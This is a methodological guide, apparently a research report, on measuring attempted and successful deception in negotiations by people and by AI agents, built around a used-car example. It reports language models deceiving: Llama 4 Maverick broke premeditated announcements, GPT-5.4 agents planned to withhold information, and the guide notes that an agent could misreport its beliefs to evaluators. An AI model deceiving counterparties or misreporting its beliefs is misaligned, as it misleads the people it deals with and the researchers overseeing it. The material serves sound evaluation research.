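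A second source of evidence is an *honest control*, the same negotiation run with a speaker that has no reason to deceive or is told to be honest. Suppose an agent working for a commission makes false claims about the car in 30 of 100 sales, and the same agent, told to be honest, does so in 8. The 8 are a rough estimate of how often it makes false claims by mistake, so 22 is a better estimate of attempted deception than 30. The control doesn't identify which of the 30 sales involved an attempt. The honesty instruction may also make the agent more careful with facts, in which case the true number of attempts is below 22.

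Changing the incentive avoids that problem, because the agent's instructions about honesty stay the same. The auditor could compare an agent paid by commission with one paid a flat fee, or compare how an agent treats a buyer who will drive the car with how it treats one who has said they will scrap the gearbox. If the agent makes false claims about the gearbox less often when they can't raise the price, that suggests the claims are strategic. *DecepEval* (2026) applies this idea to 1,532 workplace cases, each with a neutral version and one that adds a pressure, incentive, opportunity or conflict that might induce deception. These additions raised deception rates across the nine models tested, including models that rarely deceived in the neutral versions.

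Llama 4 Maverick's behaviour in the Diner's Dilemma shows why incentives matter even when a model plans to break its word. It broke 98.4% of its announcements, almost always as planned, by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. All five copies did this and earned about 3.00 each, compared with 2.00 if everyone had ordered the expensive meal. The announcements were false and premeditated, but they are poor evidence of whether the model would cheat a buyer.

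### Attempts that contain no false statement

False statements are the easiest attempts at deception to count. Shi reviewed 50 benchmarks of deception by language models and found that they mostly cover fabrication, with much less on omission or misleading emphasis. Research on human negotiators suggests that counting only false statements misses a large share of attempts.

Schweitzer and Croson (1999), in *Curtailing Deception*, studied 74 pairs of negotiators and found that direct questions greatly reduced lies of omission but may have increased outright lies. Rogers and colleagues describe a simulated sale, from that research, of a computer with a faulty hard drive. Sellers never told buyers about the fault unless buyers asked directly. Counting only false statements could therefore make sellers look most honest when buyers don't ask about the fault and never learn of it.

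Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth*, found that people disclosed more when a question presupposed a problem than when it was general or presupposed no problem. For the car, the three versions would be "What's wrong with the gearbox?", "How's the car?" and "The gearbox is fine, isn't it?" An auditor should test each version, along with a buyer who doesn't ask about the gearbox.

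In two pilot studies and six experiments, Rogers and colleagues found that paltering was common in negotiations and that many negotiators preferred it to lying. Negotiators who paltered got results similar to those who lied. When the deception came to light, the people they had misled judged the two tactics about equally harshly. The negotiators thought paltering was more ethical, perhaps because they could tell themselves that every word was true.

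Language models can also plan to withhold information without saying anything false. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, a 2026 conference paper by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, tested this in a survival simulation that didn't involve bargaining. Four copies of GPT-5.4, set to low reasoning effort, explored four regions and tried to keep a shared settlement supplied with food and water for ten rounds. Each agent saw only its own region. In each round, it wrote a private plan, could send one public and one private message, and then acted.

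The agents' goals differed across three conditions. In the first, all four agents had the goal of keeping the settlement alive. In the second, each had the goal of ending with the most resources. In the third, two had the survival goal, one had the resource goal, and one had the goal of visiting every region. Each condition had 50 trials and produced 2,000 observations, each covering one agent in one round, for a total of 6,000.

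Fixed rules compared each message with what its sender had seen, and an LLM judge then decided whether the private plan showed matching deceptive intent. In 61% to 93% of the rounds with planned deception, the agent sent no deceptive message. It either stayed silent or sent reports that were true but incomplete. The percentages in Shi's thesis convert to these counts:

| Agents' goals | Rounds with planned deception | Of these, no deceptive message | Of these, at least one deceptive message |
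|---|---|---|---|
| All want survival | 95 (4.75%) | 58 (61.1%) | 37 |
| Mixed | 203 (10.15%) | 173 (85.2%) | 30 |
| All want the most resources | 493 (24.65%) | 458 (92.9%) | 35 |

The competitive agents' plans contain five times as much deception as the cooperative agents' plans. An auditor who looked for this planned deception only in the messages would find 37, 30 and 35 cases, and might conclude that the agents' goals made no difference.

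The choice of unit also affects the size of the gap. When all the agents wanted survival, 28.65% of the messages that the rules could check were deceptive, compared with 21.65% when they all competed. But the competitive agents sent less than half as many messages, so the gap was much larger per agent per round, at 23.25% versus 7.95%.

The 61% to 93% range is not an estimate of how often agents try to deceive by silence. The template in the thesis invites agents to plan to withhold information. It tells each agent to consider what is "in your interest to share or keep private" and to write down "your strategy, including what you will/won't share", although Shi and colleagues say that the prompts did not refer to deception or strategy. The judge also didn't see what the agent had observed, so it could count a plan to "share nothing" as deception even if the agent had nothing to share.

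Even a real plan to withhold information may not be an attempt to deceive. An agent that keeps quiet about gold it has found may only want to keep the gold, much as a seller keeps a price limit private. The study shows convincingly that reading the messages alone misses planned withholding. An auditor would have to apply the omission rule to each case to decide how much of that withholding is deception.

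### Honest talk that coders count as deception

The cooperative agents in the survival simulation sent false messages most often but planned deception least often. Shi suggests that they tended to produce plausible reports about things they hadn't seen, and had more opportunity to do so because they sent more messages.

The coding rules probably added to the total. A message about a region its sender had never visited counted as fabrication, even if the sender was accurately repeating another agent's report. Reporting "some" food after seeing five units counted as distorting the truth. In the car sale, similar rules would penalise an agent for passing on a mechanic's report or for calling several scratches "some scratches". The fact sheet should therefore include what the agent heard from others, and a vague word should count only if it would mislead an ordinary buyer about something material.

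Treating conventional bargaining behaviour as deception can also inflate the count. *Do Language Models Deceive?* reports deception in 44% of competitive interactions in simulated art auctions, based on the models' own labels for their tactics. These labels included "false disinterest", though most bidders expect others to hide their enthusiasm for a painting. Human writers sometimes use equally broad categories. *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation* lists bluffing, exaggeration and posturing as deceptive tactics, as well as outright misrepresentation.

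The auditor should ask the judge which fact a message contradicts or conceals, and require the exact words, rather than ask whether the message is deceptive. "She's a lovely little runner" then passes as puffery, which is sales talk too vague to be true or false, but "She changes gear perfectly" doesn't, because a mechanic could check it.

Searching for suspicious words is an unreliable way to count attempted deception. Shi first tried to identify planned deception by searching the agents' plans for terms such as "strategic", "private" and "hide". About 94% of the flagged cases were false positives, because agents often wrote about being strategic and then reported honestly. The LLM judge had a false-positive rate below 5% in a manual review.

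Incoherent text can look like lying. A seller's agent that writes "I can't pay more than $6,000" has probably confused its role with the buyer's. The coder should give such messages their own label. For false claims that make sense, the coder can check whom they favour. Suppose a seller's agent makes 40 false claims about a car. If 22 make the car sound better and 18 make it sound worse, most are probably slips. If 38 make it sound better, carelessness is a poor explanation, although the agent may have learned an optimistic sales style without intending to deceive any particular buyer.

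Coders should not know which transcripts come from the honest control, and at least two people should label a sample independently. In the house-sale study, agreement among three human reviewers was 0.67 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between GPT-4.1 and the reviewers averaged 0.62. With labels this uncertain, the difference between 7% for o4-mini and 3% for humans is weak evidence that the model invents offers more often.

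Changes to the coding rules can matter even more. The main text of Shi's thesis reports planned deception in 24.65% of rounds when all the agents competed, while a table in the appendix gives 42.35%. Both tables have the same survival rates and message volumes, and the thesis mentions revisions to the classifier, so both figures probably come from the same transcripts, coded under different rules. If so, the rules alone changed the rate by nearly 18 percentage points.

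## Finding out what a human counterparty believed

A transcript can show that a seller's agent said a failing gearbox was in good condition, but not whether the buyer believed it. A buyer who replies "great, thanks" may already be planning to call a mechanic. Researchers can ask people how likely they think something is, or infer it from what they choose. Economists call both methods *belief elicitation*.

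### Asking the buyer

The researcher should ask about the fact, with a question such as "How likely is it that this car's gearbox is sound?" Asking "Was the agent honest about the gearbox?" measures the buyer's opinion of the agent, which can differ from their belief about the gearbox. One buyer may trust the agent but suspect that the owner never told it about a fault. Another may assume that the agent would say anything to make a sale, yet think the gearbox is sound because the test drive went well. Asking about honesty also hints that someone may have lied, which can create the suspicion the researcher wants to measure.

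A question about the gearbox can also arouse suspicion if it is the only one. The researcher can put it in a list with questions about the tyres, the battery and the bodywork, all worded the same way.

Buyers should answer before and after the negotiation. To measure the effect of a lie, the researcher should compare the second answers of buyers who were lied to with those of buyers in the honest control, who hear about the fault. The change between a buyer's two answers can understate the effect. The routine assurance only raises the buyer's confidence in the gearbox from 70% to about 72%, but buyers in the honest control end up close to 0%. The first answers show whether the two groups started with similar beliefs, and whether the agent created a false belief or maintained an existing one.

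A buyer who has just answered a question about the gearbox is more likely to ask the agent about it, and a direct question can change what the agent discloses. The researcher can check for this by asking only a random half of the buyers the first set of questions. If that half bargains differently from the other, the questions have affected the negotiation.

The best time for the second set is after the agent's last message about the car but before the buyer commits to a price. Someone who has just paid $7,500 has a reason to persuade themselves that the car is good. The buyer also needs to know that the agent will never see the answers. Otherwise, the buyer may claim to doubt the gearbox in the hope of a discount.

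The answer should be a probability, because a yes-or-no answer hides differences that matter to the price. A buyer who is 72% sure that the gearbox is sound and one who is 96% sure would both say "yes", but the first would pay at most about $8,440 for the car and the second at most about $8,920. People who find percentages awkward can answer a frequency question instead, such as "Out of 100 cars like this one, how many would have a sound gearbox?"

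### Paying for accurate answers

Buyers have little reason to think hard about a survey question, so experimenters often pay them based on how accurate their answers are. The payment rule has to let buyers earn the most, on average, by reporting what they actually believe. Paying a dollar for each percentage point placed on the right answer would fail, because someone who was 70% sure would earn the most on average by claiming to be 100% sure.

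The *quadratic scoring rule* solves this problem in theory. It gives each answer the score

S = 1 − (x − p)²,

where p is the probability the buyer reports, and x is 1 if the gearbox turns out to be sound and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the buyer is 70% sure. If they report 0.7, they score 0.91 when the gearbox is sound and 0.51 when it is failing, so they expect 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. If they report 1, they score 1 or 0, and expect only 0.70.

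More generally, a buyer whose true belief is q expects a score of

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

The buyer can change only the last term, which is smallest when p = q. But squaring makes the penalty for small errors tiny. Reporting 0.6 instead of 0.7 makes that term 0.01, a loss of ten cents if a perfect score pays $10. The rule therefore discourages large exaggeration much more than careless rounding.

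Some people will also accept a lower expected payment in return for certainty. Reporting 0.5 guarantees a score of 0.75 whatever the state of the gearbox, and a cautious buyer may prefer that to an average of 0.79. The *binarized scoring rule* deals with this by using the score as the chance of winning a fixed prize. Even a cautious buyer who wants the prize should then report honestly, because that gives the best chance of winning it.

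| Reported chance that the gearbox is sound | Chance of the prize if it is sound | Chance of the prize if it is failing | Overall chance for a buyer who is 70% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 79% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 78% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

People don't respond to the binarized rule as the theory predicts. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) found that participants reported their beliefs less truthfully when they were told how the rule worked. When participants simply chose among the rule's possible payoffs, most didn't choose the theoretically best option. An earlier version, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), reported an error rate above 40% when the incentives were transparent, with only 15% of participants consistently telling the truth. Participants were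 most truthful when the experimenters withheld the numbers describing the incentives.

The false reports tended towards the middle of the scale, and the table shows a possible reason. Reporting 60% instead of 70% lowers the chance of the prize by 7 points if the gearbox is sound but raises it by 13 points if the gearbox is failing. The change looks attractive to someone who overlooks that the gearbox is more than twice as likely to be sound as failing.

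Such a bias would make lies look less effective than they are. Suppose every buyer shifts their report a fifth of the way towards 50%. Buyers who believe the lie report about 68% instead of 72%, and buyers who heard about the fault report 10% instead of 0%, so the measured difference falls from 72 points to about 58. The comparison still shows that the lie misled people. But a study that counted buyers as deceived only if they reported being at least 95% sure would find no deceived buyers, even in the market where the assurance leaves buyers 96% sure.

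Researchers should still ask buyers what they believed. Sutter (2007), in *Deception through telling the truth?!*, paid nothing for accurate answers, citing earlier evidence that payment makes no significant difference. A sensible compromise is to pay for accuracy, tell buyers truthfully that an honest answer gives them the best chance of the prize, and leave the formula out of the main instructions. Researchers can also test the payment rule on something with a known probability, such as drawing a red ball from a bag of 70 red and 30 blue balls. If many participants report 60%, their answers about the gearbox probably have the same bias.

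Buyers can also use their answers as insurance, which economists call *hedging*. Suppose a study pays a buyer $20 if the car they bought has a sound gearbox and nothing if it doesn't, plus $20 times their quadratic score. A buyer who is 70% sure and says so receives $38.20 if the gearbox is sound and $10.20 if it isn't. If they say 50%, they receive $35 or $15. Saying 50% overstates their doubts and costs them 80 cents on average, but it makes the bad outcome $4.80 better. The study can remove this reason to hedge by tossing a coin to decide whether it pays for the deal or for the answer, never both.

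### Inferring beliefs from bids

A buyer's willingness to pay is indirect evidence of what they believe, and buyers reveal it without answering questions about the gearbox. In the car example, the most a buyer would pay is $9,000 minus $2,000 times the chance they assign to a fault. Someone who would pay at most $8,400 therefore puts that chance at 30%.

But buyers leave room to haggle, so they don't offer the most they would pay. The same calculation would imply that a buyer who opens at $6,500 thinks a fault is 125% likely.

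One solution is to measure the buyer's maximum outside the negotiation. The buyer writes down the highest price they would pay, and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the buyer's figure, the buyer buys the car at the drawn price. Writing down too little risks missing a good purchase, and writing down too much risks overpaying, so the buyer does best by writing down their true maximum. This is the BDM method, named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. A version of it also elicits probabilities, but explaining the incentives backfired there too. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) found that participants who had seen the incentives made more false reports because they misunderstood them. These participants spent as long on the task as those who had not seen the incentives, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

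The other solution is to compare groups. Suppose buyers pay an average of $7,222 after the routine assurance and $6,500 after an honest disclosure. If buyer and seller split the apparent gap equally in both groups, each extra dollar of perceived value adds 50 cents to the price. The $722 difference in price then implies a $1,444 difference in perceived value. Dividing that by the $2,000 repair gives a difference in belief of about 72 percentage points, which direct questions should also produce. If the two methods give very different figures, the buyers' answers or the assumption about how they bargain is wrong.

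Bids also reflect circumstances unrelated to belief. A buyer whose old car just broke down may offer a lot for a car they distrust. A buyer who wants only the engine and body panels will bid the same whatever they think of the gearbox. Random assignment balances such differences between groups, but one buyer's bid is still not a reliable measure of that buyer's belief.

### Choices that depend on a message

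Economists have often studied belief in lies with a much simpler game. In Gneezy's *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (2005), a sender knew how much money two options would pay each player. The sender told a receiver either "Option A will earn you more money than option B" or the reverse. The receiver, who knew nothing about the payoffs, then picked an option. Option A always paid the receiver more and option B always paid the sender more, so telling the receiver that B would earn them more was a lie.

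*Deception* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013) reports that about 80% of receivers followed the message and that senders expected about 80% to do so. Sutter repeated the experiment in Germany with 285 pairs, using euros instead of dollars. After choosing a message, each sender said which option they expected the receiver to pick.

| Option A pays (sender, receiver) | Option B pays (sender, receiver) | Senders who lied, Gneezy | Senders who lied, Sutter | Senders who told the truth but expected the receiver to pick B, Sutter | Receivers who followed the message, Sutter |
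|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 36% | 44% | 25% | 67% |
| 5, 15 | 6, 5 | 17% | 35% | 28% | 75% |
| 5, 15 | 15, 5 | 52% | 59% | 32% | 74% |

Senders lied more when they had more to gain. Receivers couldn't see the stakes and followed the message about equally often in all three versions. If receivers followed lies as often as true messages, lies succeeded in about 29%, 26% and 44% of Sutter's pairs. Most of the variation in this rate comes from how often senders lied.

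A receiver who follows a message may barely believe it. With nothing else to go on, a receiver should follow a message whether they think it is 51% likely to be true or are certain of it. Some receivers ignore the message. Hurkens and Kartik, cited by Sutter, asked receivers what they would do after each possible message, and about a third picked the same option either way. If a third of Sutter's receivers did that too, and half of them happened to pick the recommended option, coincidence would account for about 17 percentage points of the 72% overall rate at which receivers followed messages. Asking for a choice after each possible message separates receivers whom the message influenced from those who would have made the same choice anyway.

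Sutter found that between 25% and 32% of all senders told the truth but expected the receiver to pick the option that was worse for the receiver. Sutter argues that these senders were trying to deceive, because they thought the receiver would disbelieve them and do the opposite. Including them raises the share of senders counted as deceptive from 44% to 67%, from 35% to 61%, and from 59% to 89%.

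A more innocent explanation is that a sender tells the truth out of principle and merely fears that the receiver won't believe it. Sutter therefore ran the game again with teams of two or three people and filmed the senders' discussions. Of 68 sender teams, 52 sent the true message, and 37 of those expected the receivers to pick the worse option. In 34 of these 37 teams, members said on tape that telling the truth would earn them more money because the other team wouldn't believe it.

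The tapes are convincing evidence about the teams, but less convincing about the individuals, whom Sutter didn't film. Talking a decision over may itself encourage strategic thinking, and teams were much more likely than individuals to tell the truth expecting not to be believed. Most of these attempts to deceive with the truth probably failed, since most receivers followed the message. A researcher who looked only for successful deception or false statements would miss these attempts.

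Deceiving by telling the truth should be rarer in ordinary bargaining. A receiver with only two options who rejects one must take the other, but a buyer who disbelieves "my client won't go below $6,900" could offer almost any lower price or leave. Sutter notes that adding even a third option may remove the incentive to use this tactic. When an agent has reason to expect disbelief, a researcher can still ask it what it expects the buyer to conclude, as Sutter asked the senders.

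Some researchers have removed the problem by giving the receiver nothing to decide. *Gender differences in lying in sender-receiver games* (Capraro, 2018) describes a variant in which the sender's choice alone determines the payoffs. This makes honest messages easier to interpret, but such a study can count only attempts at deception, because the receiver's belief no longer affects the payoffs.

*Information Asymmetry and Deception* measured beliefs as well as messages. An investor could send money to another player, the investee, and the experimenters multiplied it by a number that only the investee knew. The investee could send the investor a message about the number. Sixty-six percent of investees sent a false message, and almost half of the investors believed what they read. Messages made investors more or less optimistic about the number, depending on what they already knew about its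 likely values. The same sales pitch could likewise reassure a first-time buyer and worry someone who knows how often these gearboxes fail.

### Labelling lies as they happen

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move their armies at the same time. The game has no dice, and players can rarely win without allies, so they make and break many promises. *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) used the game to record lies as they happened, along with whether the receiver suspected them. Players wrote to each other through a bot, which held every message until its sender had marked it as truthful or as a lie. The receiver then marked whether they thought it was a lie.

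The 12 games produced 17,289 messages. In the nine games used to train lie-detection software, senders marked 591 of 13,132 messages as lies, and receivers suspected 566. These were mostly different messages.

The paper reports that "Humans spot 88.3% of lies", but its other figures contradict this. In the two games used for testing, senders marked 207 messages as lies, and receivers caught 42 of them, or about 20%. The 88.3% must be the share of all messages that receivers judged correctly, including the many true ones they believed.

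The rest of the table follows from the paper's *F1 score* for human lie detection, a measure that combines the share of lies caught with the share of suspicions that were right. It equals

2 × lies caught / (2 × lies caught + lies missed + false alarms).

Peskov and colleagues report a score of 22.5 out of 100. Receivers caught 42 lies and missed 165, so that score implies about 124 false alarms. The comparison used 2,475 messages from the test games, which leaves about 2,144 true messages that receivers believed.

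| | Receiver suspected a lie | Receiver didn't suspect a lie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender marked the message as a lie | 42 | 165 | 207 |
| Sender marked the message as truthful | about 124 | about 2,144 | 2,268 |
| Total | about 166 | about 2,309 | 2,475 |

The receivers were right about 2,186 messages (42 + 2,144), or 88.3% of the total. A receiver who believed every message would have been right 91.6% of the time and caught no lies. When lies are rare, overall accuracy is almost useless as a measure of how well people detect them.

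The receivers did, however, suspect a larger share of the lies (about 20%) than of the true messages (about 5%). A suspected message was therefore more likely to be a lie than an unsuspected one, even though three in four suspicions were wrong.

The other 80% of lies may not all have succeeded, because a receiver who doesn't suspect a lie hasn't necessarily changed their mind. They may already have held the false belief, or thought the message too vague to matter. They may also have had a 40% suspicion, which a choice between "truth" and "lie" can't record. Peskov and colleagues did call a lie "successful" if the player had marked it as a lie and others believed it, and they paid a $10 bonus to the player with the most successful lies.

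A recipient's marking a message as truthful doesn't show what they believed about the sender's plans. In the first message of an example on the University of Maryland's *Diplomacy* dataset page, Russia greeted Turkey, proposed an alliance and asked for its views on the board. Russia marked the message as a lie, and Turkey marked it as truthful. Turkey may have become more confident that Russia wouldn't attack, or it may have seen a standard opening with nothing in it to call a lie. Asking Turkey before and after the message how likely a Russian attack was would have shown whether its confidence changed.

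A receiver may mark a message as a lie without suspecting deception. In one of the games, Germany joked that it had been silent because it was away brewing lager. Italy replied that it would take the joke literally and mark it as a lie, although it didn't think Germany meant to deceive anyone. The dataset also has a separate code for messages that receivers never labelled. Software that treats those messages as believed will overstate how often lies succeed.

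The labelling may have changed the players' behaviour, because someone who has to judge every message is likely to be warier than someone who only reads the messages. A bargaining study that used the same procedure would need a comparison group that bargains without labelling.

For some lies, the players' moves provide better evidence of belief than the labels do. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, counted 842 lies in the full dataset and classed 286 of them as deceptive moves. In the paper's opening example, France believed Italy's false promise to move an army to Munich and lost two territories as a result. When a lie concerns a move, a researcher can check whether the listener gave orders that make sense only if they believed it. This has the same weakness as inferring beliefs from bids, because players can have several reasons for the same move.

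### When the other side is an AI agent

Some of the same researchers later put people in games with Cicero, an AI agent that Meta introduced in 2022 to play Diplomacy in ordinary English. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the other seats. The human players knew they would face a computer but not which opponents it controlled. They labelled the messages they sent and received, much as in the 2020 study.

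Cicero's messages had no honesty labels, so the researchers looked for broken commitments. They trained software to extract promised moves from messages, then compared those moves with the ones each player made.

| Messages received by people | Number | Suspected lies | Broken commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Cicero | 6,960 | 14.4% | 0.76% |
| From other people | 2,276 | 7.1% | 1.5% |

People suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected each other, although it broke commitments about half as often as they did. If broken commitments are a fair guide to deception, measuring deception by suspicion would wrongly rank Cicero as more deceptive than the people.

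These rates are a rough guide at best. About half of the broken commitments that the software flagged were errors, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It could check promises about particular moves but not false offers of friendship. It also counted a commitment as broken when a player changed plans for a good reason and didn't tell the other side. The rates are based on only 53 flagged messages from Cicero and 35 from people, so a few systematic errors could change the comparison.

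The extra suspicion may have been a reaction to talking to a machine. Players became better at identifying Cicero as the games went on, and some may have marked clumsy or inconsistent messages as lies. A study that compares an honest AI agent with a deceptive one should therefore give both groups of buyers the same information about whether they are dealing with an AI. Otherwise, the researcher can't separate the effect of the deception from the effect of knowing that the agent is an AI.

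People were also poor at detecting each other's lies in these games. They marked 162 of the 2,276 messages from other people as suspected lies, but only five of those were among the 45 that the senders had marked as lies. Choosing 162 messages at random would have caught about three.

Wongkamjan and colleagues noted that fully measuring deception would require comparing the listener's beliefs before and after the message, and left that to future work. But they did record something similar for moves. Players entered their intended moves before each round of negotiation, so the researchers could see when someone adopted a move that another player had suggested. People followed 10.9% of such suggestions from Cicero and 21.1% of those from other people.

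A bargaining study could use this method by having buyers write down the most they would pay before and after the agent speaks to them. The change would reflect honest persuasion as well as deception, so the study would still need an honest control. Cicero is a specialised system from 2022, so its persuasion rate is little evidence of how people respond to current agents.

### Seeming fair while misleading

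Researchers often ask people after a negotiation whether the other side was fair or trustworthy. Those answers help predict whether a customer will come back, but they can be a poor guide to whether the customer holds false beliefs.

In *The Misrepresentation Game* (2016), Gratch, Nazari and Johnson studied how negotiators can gain by lying about their preferences while still seeming nice. In *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations* (2016), Nazari and Gratch described the problem as how to gain disproportionate rewards while seeming honest and fair, and tested the idea against a large collection of face-to-face negotiations between people.

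Suppose the car's buyer and seller also have to agree on a handover date and on who keeps a set of winter tyres. A late handover is worth $400 to the seller, who has no use for the tyres. The seller's agent says that both matter equally to the seller, then concedes the tyres in return for the late date. The buyer thinks that each side has made a similar sacrifice and rates the agent as very fair. If the buyer had known that the tyres were worthless to the seller, they could have asked for the tyres and $200 off the price, and the seller would still have been better off agreeing than giving up the late date.

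Researchers should ask the human about each fact that the agent has a reason to misrepresent, including its client's preferences. For example, asking a buyer "How much do you think the tyres are worth to the seller?" would reveal a false belief about the seller's preferences. A question about fairness would not reveal this, because a deceived buyer may still be satisfied with the deal. Researchers should report ratings of the agent's character separately.

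### Turning answers into a success rate

To calculate a conditional success rate, a researcher must choose how sure of a false claim a buyer has to be to count as deceived. This threshold can determine the result. After the routine assurance, buyers are about 72% sure that the gearbox is sound, so every lie succeeds with a threshold of 50% and none does with a threshold of 90%. A study should set its threshold in advance and also report the average belief, so that readers can see how much the threshold matters.

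Some buyers would pass the threshold even without a lie. Suppose 80 of 100 buyers who heard the lie are more than 50% sure that the failing gearbox is sound, and so are 5 of 100 buyers in the honest control, because they misread the disclosure or didn't take it seriously. The lie then caused about 75 false beliefs per 100 sales. Nobody can say which buyers it misled, because no buyer went through both versions.

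How many buyers a study needs depends on which difference it is looking for. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number in each group is roughly

15.7 × (standard deviation / difference)².

If buyers' answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, detecting a 10-point difference between groups takes about 100 buyers per group. Detecting the 2-point shift that the routine assurance causes would take about 2,450 per group. Even a small study would almost certainly detect the 72-point gap between lying and honest disclosure.

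## Finding out what an AI counterparty believed

Asking a human buyer about the gearbox during a negotiation may lead the buyer to ask the seller about it. When the buyer is an AI agent, researchers can avoid this problem by questioning a copy of the conversation, as in the knowledge check for a seller's agent. In the original conversation, the agent continues bargaining without having seen the question.

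### Questioning a copy

The copy needs everything the buyer's agent had at that moment, including its private instructions, the messages so far and any notes it keeps. A copy without the notes from the test drive may believe the seller when the original would not.

Before the negotiation starts, the researcher should choose the points at which to question copies of the buyer. These should include at least one before the seller's first message and one just before the buyer commits to a price. Because the original buyer never sees the questions, the researcher can also question copies after every seller message to find out which message changed the buyer's belief. Each copy should get only one question, so that a question about the tyres can't affect the answer about the gearbox.

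Two copies of an agent may give different answers, so the researcher should ask several, perhaps 20, and average the results. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) put the same questions to models repeatedly, choosing questions where ambiguity or indifference could not explain a contradiction. Leading models rarely contradicted themselves, but models further trained on a narrow task often did. A dealer's agent trained only to haggle may also contradict itself, so one answer from it is weak evidence of what it believed.

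A copy may also differ from the original if the researcher makes it before the original has finished reasoning. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, copied models after a first stretch of written reasoning, compared the copies' beliefs, and found that a model's beliefs change meaningfully as it reasons. A copy made when the seller's message arrives may think the gearbox is sound, while the original later notices that the seller avoided the question. If the software allows it, the researcher should copy the buyer after it has reasoned but before it writes its reply.

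The researcher can ask the copy to state a probability, or calculate one from the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) used both methods. For the second, the researcher asks a yes-or-no question and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. If a buyer's agent is asked whether the gearbox is sound and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.36 and "No" a probability of 0.14, its implied belief that the gearbox is sound is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.14) = 72%. The companies behind the closed models in the study didn't provide these probabilities, so the second method worked only for models with public weights.

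Neither method guarantees a sincere answer, because the copy still has its instructions to bargain. The researcher should tell the copy that the seller will never see its answer, as they would tell a human buyer.

### Asking the agent itself, or another model

Some studies have the bargaining agent report its beliefs as it negotiates. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, requires the buyer to estimate the seller's reservation price with each move, and the seller can't see the estimate. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a supplier that doesn't know whether demand is high or low privately writes down what it believes about the buyer with every reply.

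In both cases, the required format puts the belief after the offer and the message. Models write from beginning to end, so the stated belief may be a justification for an offer the model has already made. Asking for the belief first is also a problem, because writing it down may change the offer. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had their agents write a short private note on strategy before each message, which carries the same risk. Asking a copy of the agent for the belief avoids both problems.

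Another approach is to give the transcript to a separate model and ask what the buyer believed. This works when the researcher can't copy the buyer, such as when the buyer's agent belongs to someone else. But the separate model doesn't have the buyer's memory or habits, so it estimates what a reader of the transcript would expect the buyer to believe. It may also mistake the buyer's politeness for agreement. If it has information that the gearbox is failing, that may affect its estimate too. A researcher who can copy the buyer in only some negotiations can test the separate model's estimates for those negotiations against the copies' answers.

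### Inferring beliefs from offers

An AI buyer, like a person, may offer less than it would pay, to leave room to haggle. The researcher can instead tell copies of the buyer that the seller has named a final price, vary that price between copies, and record which ones accept. If a car is worth $9,000 without a fault and $7,000 with one, and copies accept at $8,400 but refuse at $8,500, the buyer's implied estimate of the chance of a fault is between 25% and 30%.

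This calculation assumes that the agent values the repair at $2,000 and follows its instructions about what it may pay. A weak model may accept a price of $9,500 when its limit is $9,000, and the researcher can then infer little from its choices about what it believed about the gearbox. The researcher can check for this by running the same test with a car that the instructions describe as sound. The copies should switch from accepting to refusing at about $9,000.

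### Checking that stated beliefs predict the next move

A model can give a plausible probability that has nothing to do with how it bargains. The simplest check is to compare the copies' answers with what the original does next. If their confidence in the gearbox rises from 70% to 96%, the car is worth $520 more to the buyer, and a buyer that splits the gap should raise its offers by about $260. If the offers don't change, the buyer may be deliberately keeping them low, or the stated belief may not be affecting them.

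A buyer's response to a final offer is easier to interpret than its response to an opening offer, which it might refuse because a lower price could follow. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) scores an action as consistent if no other action would do better given the belief the model stated. If the model stated several possibilities, the score weights each by the probability the model gave it. For example, a buyer that is 96% sure the gearbox is sound values the car at $8,920, so refusing a final price of $7,500 would be inconsistent.

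*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) develops two tests that don't require knowing what the model wants. The first checks whether the stated belief contains everything the model knows about the fact. Suppose copies of a buyer put the chance that a car's gearbox is sound at 70% in 200 sales at the same price, and accept in 100 of them. If 85 of the accepted cars and 55 of the refused ones turn out to have sound gearboxes, the copies noticed clues that their stated 70% left out. The second test checks whether actions shift in a consistent direction as the stated belief rises. Buyers who report more confidence in the gearbox should accept a price of $7,500 more often.

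Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to GPT-5 (at two reasoning settings), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical diagnosis tasks. They asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. Every combination of model and task failed the first test, though often by a small margin. Adding a model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. On the second test, nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, six were inconclusive and one failed.

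Smolin and Wilder's results are more encouraging. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings, one of which was Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. They inferred a single number for the model's belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For capable models, these predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. The models' stated probabilities were fairly good measures of this number. Weaker models were much less predictable, so these checks matter most in a study that uses a small, cheap model as its buyer.

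Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated enough agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass the checks. For most bargaining studies this seems a smaller worry than noise, because the copy gains nothing by lying to the researcher.

### Belief misalignment

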